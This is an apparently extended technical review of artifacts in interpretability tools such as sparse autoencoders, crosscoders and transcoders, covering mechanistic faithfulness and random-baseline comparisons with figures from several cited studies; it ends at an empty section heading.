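Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones at once, which splitting doesn't explain. The researchers illustrate the likely cause with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every colored shape with six latents, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the combinations even if color and shape are independent, just as it favored the warning sign over the red triangle.

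Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. It broke a latent for rugby into sports, words that start with R, and Ireland. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

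These decompositions show that latents in a large SAE often have internal structure, but they don't prove that GPT-2 lacks a feature for Einstein. A model could have such a feature with a direction close to those for related concepts. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance unexplained, and because it too has to describe each direction with few latents, the parts it finds may also be artifacts. The study better supports the conclusion that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic units, at least for the two small models it examined. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

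Whether a split latent is false depends on what people conclude from it. In one Gemma Scope SAE, the feature "starts with L" had split into one latent for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. A classifier that used both recognized L words clearly better than one that used either alone. Together, the two latents describe the feature accurately and in finer detail. Absorption also divides a feature among several latents, but a researcher who combines all the latents labeled "starts with S" still misses the word "short".

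If a model represents color and shape separately, a latent for blue squares can correctly show that an activation contains both blue and square, but it is misleading because the model has no dedicated feature for the combination. Anyone who wants to remove blue from the model's activations would also have to find the latents for blue circles and blue triangles. Counting latents would also give the wrong number of features, since a dictionary of combinations for ten colors and ten shapes would have 100 latents for 20 features.

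### Concepts wrongly attributed to fine-tuning

Companies make chat models by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further, for example on conversations. To find out which concepts this adds, researchers can train a crosscoder on both models and look for "chat-only" latents, whose decoder direction has almost zero length in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined these latents using the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty had 3,176 of them, and most were not specific to the chat model.

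The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the combined length of its two decoder directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \left( \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2 \right).$$

The sparsity penalty can produce a false chat-only latent in two ways. In the first, complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty shrinks the latent's base direction to zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the latent's value is 1, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.3. A base direction of length $b$ contributes $(0.1 - b)^2 + 0.3b$ to the loss. That is 0.03 for the correct length of 0.1 but only 0.01 for a length of zero. By the same calculation, the best length in the chat model is 0.85, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

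In latent decoupling, both models contain the concept, but the crosscoder represents it with a separate latent for each. A shared latent with directions of length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum in the sparsity penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with a direction of length 1, also add 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

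Their test, called latent scaling, checks whether a chat-only latent helps to explain the base model after all. It multiplies the latent's contribution to the chat model by a number $\beta$ and finds the value that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, z_j(i)\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}(i) \right\rVert_2^2 ,$$

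where $i$ runs over the inputs. Dividing by the corresponding number for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share equally. To separate the two causes, the researchers repeated the calculation on two parts of the base activations. If the concept is in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it, and the cause is decoupling. Both were common. On the test for decoupling, many chat-only latents had ratios as high as those of latents known to be shared.

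The researchers then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing the length of their directions. This removes the pressure that causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a separate pair counts as two latents toward the limit and a shared latent counts as one. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed both tests. They responded, for example, to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and various kinds of requests that the model refuses.

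Minder and colleagues showed with an intervention that the better labels also reflect behavior. They added chat-only latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific by the lengths of their directions. Adding the top half of these closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the bottom half closed 6%.

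Ranking the original crosscoder's latents by length did not help find the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling worked almost as well as using the BatchTopK crosscoder. With all their latents added, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. The original crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but had mislabeled many latents as chat-only.

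The new rule has its own bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one, so the crosscoder may miss some concepts that really are new. When the researchers removed this bias, they got more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more genuine chat-only latents. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behavior as their latents did. Even a latent that passes both tests may not represent a new concept, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

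## Transcoders that report computations the model does not perform

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers read it as an account of how the layer computes that output. That account can be false even if every prediction is correct, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. Researchers call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it computes the outputs the same way as the layer it replaces.

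Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, admits underestimating how much changed when the field moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024. If an SAE's latents each have one clear meaning and together reproduce the activation, they validly describe its contents, even if inconveniently. A transcoder can meet the same standard and still give the wrong mechanism, which may behave differently from the model on new inputs.

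Much work now relies on transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used them to replace a model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They then graphed how the latents influence one another and the model's answer. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the MLPs it replaces. When they tested the graphs by changing latents in the real model, the predicted effects were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later.

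Olah shows that a transcoder can learn a false mechanism even within a single layer. Having to match the model after every layer should still limit how far the transcoder's computation differs from the model's. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another's memory after every step would probably be the same program.

### A latent for one repeated input

Olah's model computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

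$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) .$$

If $x_i$ is −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made a fraction of the training inputs identical, all equal to

$$\mathbf{p} = [1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ \ldots] .$$

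With $\mathbf{p}$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent, which contributes

$$\mathbf{p}\ \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

to the output. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On the repeated input, $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3, so the latent has a value of 1 and outputs $\mathbf{p}$, which is the right answer. On an input with only one nonzero number, $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is at most 1 and the latent stays off.

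Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It reduces the sparsity penalty because one latent fires on $\mathbf{p}$ instead of three. The latents for the first three numbers had rotated so that they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$, much as absorption turns the encoder of a "starts with S" latent away from the word "short".

A datapoint feature would be correct if the model had memorized $\mathbf{p}$, and language models probably do memorize some texts. But the absolute-value function treats every number separately and has no special rule for $\mathbf{p}$. The datapoint feature gives exactly the right output on $\mathbf{p}$, but not if the first number rises from 1 to 1.1. The function then returns 1.1, 1 and 1 in the first three positions, while the datapoint feature with the values above returns 1.1 in all three.

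Datapoint features form only when the transcoder's training data contains repetition and its training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, the product of the two determined whether such a feature formed. Large collections of web text repeat many passages, including software licenses and legal notices, so the repetition condition is easy to meet in practice.

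### Jacobian matching

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $\mathbf{p}$, the Jacobians of the true function and of the datapoint feature (again with $\lambda = 1$) are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

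The ones off the diagonal mean that each output depends on all three inputs. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for such differences to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Here it equals 6, although the reconstruction error at $\mathbf{p}$ is zero. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive for a real layer, so Olah uses an equivalent average over random directions $\mathbf{v}$, with a scaling constant $K$:

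$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\ K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\mathbf{v} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The Jacobian is informative about mechanisms because, in a ReLU layer, it is the sum of the products of each active neuron's output and input weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. Comparing Jacobians over many inputs therefore compares what the neurons do and ignores arbitrary differences in how the network stores them.

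In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated. Olah notes that a transcoder might get around the method by learning latents with large weights and very negative offsets, which strongly affect the Jacobian but barely add to the sparsity penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the advantage of such latents.

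The other limit is that a perfect match may be undesirable if the model uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, the layer's Jacobian contains one large component for it and about nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would copy side effects of superposition. Olah calls the whole note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

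### Jacobians of transcoders for real models

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and those of the layers they replace in an 18-layer language model (*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, another preliminary note from Anthropic). The similarity appeared to fall as the transcoders grew. An alternative design, which replaces latents with a sparse set of linear transformations, scored clearly higher.

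The similarity is low partly because each active latent responds to only one direction in the input. A transcoder with 50 active latents can therefore respond to at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer can respond to many more. But Lindsey and colleagues also think that transcoders misrepresent some computations. Their transcoders divided addition into a table of separate facts, with latents for cases such as a 6 plus a 9 giving a final digit of 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them by simple transformations of that arrangement. If so, the table gives correct sums but does not describe how the model computes them.

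In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for the source of the similarity that does exist. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents are near copies of individual neurons in the original MLP, with almost the same input and output directions. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, these latents made up 7% of one transcoder's dictionary but 53% of its active latents. In a late layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached 0.05.

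Almost half of the active latents therefore did very little to improve the match with the layer's local behavior. These latents may still help people understand the layer. In one case, transcoder latents for "red" combined several neurons that each also responded to other things, such as transparency or words that sound like "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts.

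Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier researchers had traced most of the computation in one layer to 28 neurons. One public transcoder for this layer had 87 latents that write to the same part of the activation. Of these, 63 closely resembled the neurons, and removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They conclude that these 24 are artifacts of training, which would make them parts of a computation the model does not perform. However, removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 may carry some of the computation but affect accuracy only when the other 63 are gone.

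Transcoders can still recover a layer's output directions better than SAEs do. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, so that each MLP's output was a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Predicting the output from the input evidently helps to find the right directions. However, 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the test was favorable because the transcoder had as many latents as the layer had neurons and the same limit of eight active at once.

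### Two steps rewritten as one

The transcoders discussed so far each replace one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the activation at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs because several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature, and a single latent can represent all of those steps. This makes the graphs smaller, but it also lets the CLT skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a network with a hand-built mechanism.

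The network receives four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The answer is true if a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer checks for the differences:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

The second layer combines the results:

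$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1) .$$

For the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ are equal instead, only $e$ is 1, and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT and ordinary per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the answer was true. In the CLT, no second-layer latent ever fired. Eight first-layer latents reproduced the outputs on their own by acting as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

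One entry in such a table could be a latent with the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$. It is 1 for the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 combinations, so it can write $e = 1$, $g = 1$ and $i = 1$ in a single step. In the real network, blocking the path from the first layer's results to the second layer removes the final answer. If the CLT were accurate, blocking that path would make no difference, because the CLT computes the final answer directly from the inputs.

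### Why extra decoders cost so little

Deep networks often have shallow equivalents, but a shallow network usually needs many more neurons. The sparsity penalty might therefore be expected to favor the original steps. It doesn't, because a latent that is already active can write to more layers at little extra cost. If the CLT simply limits the number of active latents, the extra writing is free. The more common penalty multiplies a latent's value by the length of all its decoder directions joined into one long vector. In simplified form, it is

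$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\ell} \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\,\ell} \rVert_2^2}\ ,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers to which latent $j$ writes. With a value of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each of two layers, one latent adds $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, to the sum. Two separate latents add 2. Over ten layers, the comparison is 3.16 against 10.

The researchers propose adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove the discount. They had not tested this, and a reader who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were spread across the layers. It might also cause a different problem, because the crosscoders that wrongly presented many concepts as specific to a chat model added up lengths in this way. Their penalty was no lower for one shared latent than for two separate ones.

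### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true mechanism in a full language model, so the evidence there is indirect. The researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each layer on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they trained in the same way, the number of active latents was similar across layers. One would expect this difference if early latents in the CLT were replacing computation that the model performs in later layers.

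They then used public transcoders for Gemma-2-2B to trace how much each layer contributed to the model's most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions accumulated steadily from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, almost all of them came from the first two layers. But different teams had trained the per-layer transcoders and the CLT, so other differences in training could explain part of the contrast. Another preliminary sign comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found that in two public CLTs, the latents that wrote mostly to later layers tended to be the ones that least resembled any neuron.

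The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to opposite conclusions about a single prediction. The MIT software license contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late latents produced this prediction. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them. The researchers concluded that the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorized correction.

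The CLT also had latents that promote "sell", but they connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, many of which only identified particular tokens. The researchers found no counterpart to the latents for lists of verbs. From the CLT alone, they would have concluded that the model had simply memorized the license.

To check whether the verb-list latents were specific to this text, the researchers had a language model write 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and compared them with 20 control prompts. The latents fired where expected on 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and on none of the controls. Subtracting the latents' directions changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a license the researchers had invented.

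These tests show that the verb-list directions affect the model's grammar on varied text. They don't show how Gemma completes the real license, since it could have memorized that passage and still use grammar elsewhere. The researchers accept that the CLT might be right here and that the per-layer transcoders might have invented the intermediate step. Olah's datapoint feature, after all, appeared in a single-layer transcoder.

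### Whether correct predictions are enough

An online reader of the study suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that faithfulness is about behavior on new kinds of input. The lookup table above would probably fail such a test. If $a$ is 2, $b$ is −1, and $c$ and $d$ are both 1, the original network gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$. The table entry is $2 + 1 + 0 - 3 = 0$, and the three entries for the other true cases are also 0, so the table gives $i = 0$.

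Georg Lange, who came up with the study's research question, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but thought faithfulness required more than that. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no new pair of numbers would reveal the difference. The reader accepted the definition but cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

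Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters, since a one-layer network can compute the same function. Lange replied that a one-layer version can't be faithful to a two-step computation, however accurate it is, because a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

The stronger requirement can still be tested by checking predictions about interventions. Changing a partial sum halfway through would affect the two multiplication methods differently, just as blocking the path between the two layers affects the toy network but not its lookup table. A transcoder that predicts the right outputs on new inputs is enough for forecasting what a model will do, but not for finding out whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it, which is one of the main reasons for tracing circuits.

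Real transcoders can fail to meet even the weaker requirement. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the error that SAEs and transcoders can introduce when they replace parts of GPT-2 and words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. Their method considers a region of activations around the original sentence, including some that no sentence would produce. It gives a guaranteed upper bound on the largest error in that region, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound. Both bounds rose in later layers, and the errors were generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. Ladner and Althoff expected transcoders to have larger errors because they have to reproduce a computation, while an SAE only has to copy its input.

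## Interpretability scores of random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often argue that an SAE has found real features by showing that people or language models can describe its latents. To test this evidence, they can apply the same method to a null model, a control that is deliberately meaningless. Suppose that 90% of the latents from a trained language model get an accurate description. If only 10% do in the control, accurate descriptions are nine times as common in the trained model, which makes them strong evidence of real features. If 85% do in the control, the ratio is only 1.06, and the descriptions provide almost no evidence, however convincing they look.

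The approach comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods drew almost the same map after the classifier's weights were replaced with random numbers. Researchers can similarly randomize a language model to test whether an SAE's latents depend on what the model has learned, or randomize part of the SAE to test whether they depend on what the SAE has learned.

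### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomized versions. The first was the model before training. The second replaced every weight with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector.

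They also included a noise control, for which the score should be low. They used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and 32 latents active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe them. Llama then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that Llama rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

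For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomized versions had overlapping results, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomized models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

These results held when Heap and colleagues retrained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size. In one of these checks, the scores depended little on the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, yet its interpretability scores were similar.

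The latents themselves did differ. For each latent, the researchers measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. With base-2 logarithms, one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models it was mostly lower and did not rise.

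One latent from a randomized model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another fired on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Both latents respond to a particular token regardless of its meaning. A latent from the eighth layer of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, which is closer to responding to a concept.

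Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens (high entropy) and still had accurate descriptions. The noise control also had high-entropy latents, but their descriptions were useless, so entropy alone does not measure abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Low entropy does not show that a network is random either, because trained models also have many single-token latents.

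### Structure that survives random weights

A latent for the token "tasks" in a random network may reflect real structure in the activations. The embedding table gives "tasks" the same vector every time, and the random layers transform that vector by a fixed rule, so the activations contain the token's identity. Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that a random network preserves or even amplifies the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE faithfully describes this simple computation.

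The argument is easiest to see for a layer that only multiplies by a random matrix $\mathbf{W}$. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions plus a little noise, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{e}$. The output is then

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{e} .$$

$\mathbf{W}$ changes the features' directions but not their strengths $\mathbf{z}$. Unless it maps some of those directions close together, an SAE that could find the features in the input can also find them in the output.

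Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU neurons. Some of the data had 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and some was Gaussian noise. SAEs could describe the data with features much more sparsely than the noise before the network, but the difference was small after it. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, in which case an SAE could find latents that reflect neither the text nor anything the model has learned. The researchers leave open whether creating or preserving structure matters more in language models.

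This reply defends an SAE as a description of activations. But researchers usually want to know what the model has learned, and they can't tell that from a latent that would also appear in an untrained network.

The choice of inputs can also make a method look worse than it is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of Adebayo and colleagues' tests depend on the images. Guided backpropagation, which had originally failed, passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Text may be a similarly undemanding test for SAEs, since a latent can score well just by responding to one word.

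Two earlier comparisons did find a difference between trained and random models. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and others at Anthropic found in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which agrees with the gap in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen, Wright and others found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

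Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are. The test may also matter. A model that reads a list of moves has to work out where the pieces now stand, so latents that only recognize single tokens would do badly on questions about the board. If this is the reason, testing for things a model has to compute could give researchers a better comparison in language too.

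### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues measured how many features an SAE misses, which even a clear gap between trained and random models would not show. They used the artificial activations mentioned earlier, whose true features they knew. Each activation was a weighted sum of, on average, 20 of the 3,200 features, which had random directions in 100 dimensions. That is 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier tests of this kind typically used about two. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present at once.

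For every true feature, the researchers found the most similar decoder direction and counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. In the easier setting, where all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although their explained variance was about 0.67. Because TopK succeeded on the same data, the activations must have contained enough information to recover the features, and the other designs failed to use it. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input makes the SAE less likely to learn a different decomposition.

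In the harder setting, the most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The distribution of frequencies helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations this well while recovering so few features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. An SAE can learn those and approximate the rest with latents that match no single feature.

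The researchers repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated artificial features. With 20 active latents, TopK had an explained variance of 0.90 and an average similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and its closest latent. BatchTopK scored 0.80 and 0.32. The designs that reconstructed better also recovered the features better, so explained variance may still be useful for ranking designs. But with 100 active latents, BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.89 and an average similarity of only 0.49.

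Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that features in their artificial data occur independently, unlike those in real text, and argue that correlations would only make the task harder. But their data may also be harder than real activations, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while their Gemma SAEs have one active latent for every 7 to 29. The 7–9% recovery rate is therefore not an estimate of what share of real features SAEs find.

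### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random variants on real activations. In a Frozen Decoder SAE, the dictionary's directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the other parameters. In a Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so chance determines which inputs tend to activate each latent, but training can still adjust the threshold and the decoder. In a Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, the directions start out random, and training can move them only as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

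The researchers used two tests besides reconstruction and interpretability. In the probing test, they used a simple classifier to recognize a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from the one latent that best separates examples with and without it. In the editing test, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

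The headline comparisons are 0.87 for a baseline against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These numbers come from different baselines. The probing score belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the editing score to the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed:

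| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder are clearly worse than the fully trained SAE at reconstruction and editing. The Frozen Encoder is also much less interpretable, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The Soft-Frozen Decoder does well on everything except probing. When the probing classifier can use five latents instead of one, even the best baseline makes about a third more errors than the fully trained SAE.

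The comparisons with baselines covered two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs for each SAE. The fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training the SAE therefore usually helps, but often by so little that a good score is weak evidence of correct features.

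In some cases, random baselines probably score close to trained SAEs on editing because of how the test is scored. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a random baseline can't score much lower. One Frozen Decoder SAE for Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at the level of guessing, and still scored 0.485.

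### What the Soft-Frozen Decoder can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They suspect that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction by making small adjustments to random directions. They also calculate that the chance of any given feature being close enough to one of the 73,728 starting directions for such adjustments to reach it is below $10^{-315}$.

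A latent in this baseline almost certainly can't match a feature exactly, but it can come much closer than the word "random" suggests. At the limit of what the rule allows, its direction is

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u} ,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely. If it chooses a real feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent points toward the feature almost 30 times as strongly as chance would allow.

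A stricter version of the baseline suggests that this freedom matters. When each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, the learned part can have a length of at most 0.31. The SAE still reached an explained variance of 0.69 and an editing score of 0.68, compared with 0.43 and 0.56 when the researchers completely froze random directions of the same kind.

In both decoder baselines, a fully trained encoder still determines when each latent fires, and the interpretability and probing scores depend directly only on that firing. A high score with random decoder directions therefore shows that a latent can have a readable firing pattern without pointing in the right direction, but not that readable patterns appear without any learning. The Frozen Encoder baseline tests that second claim better, and most of its latents are much harder to describe.

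Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They have not tested transcoders or crosscoders and don't claim that the gaps would be the same for those methods. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, and score them on every metric offered as evidence of meaningful features. They also advise doing several training runs where possible and examining the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. One of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so most laboratories could train a set of baselines.

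### Chance matches in a large dictionary

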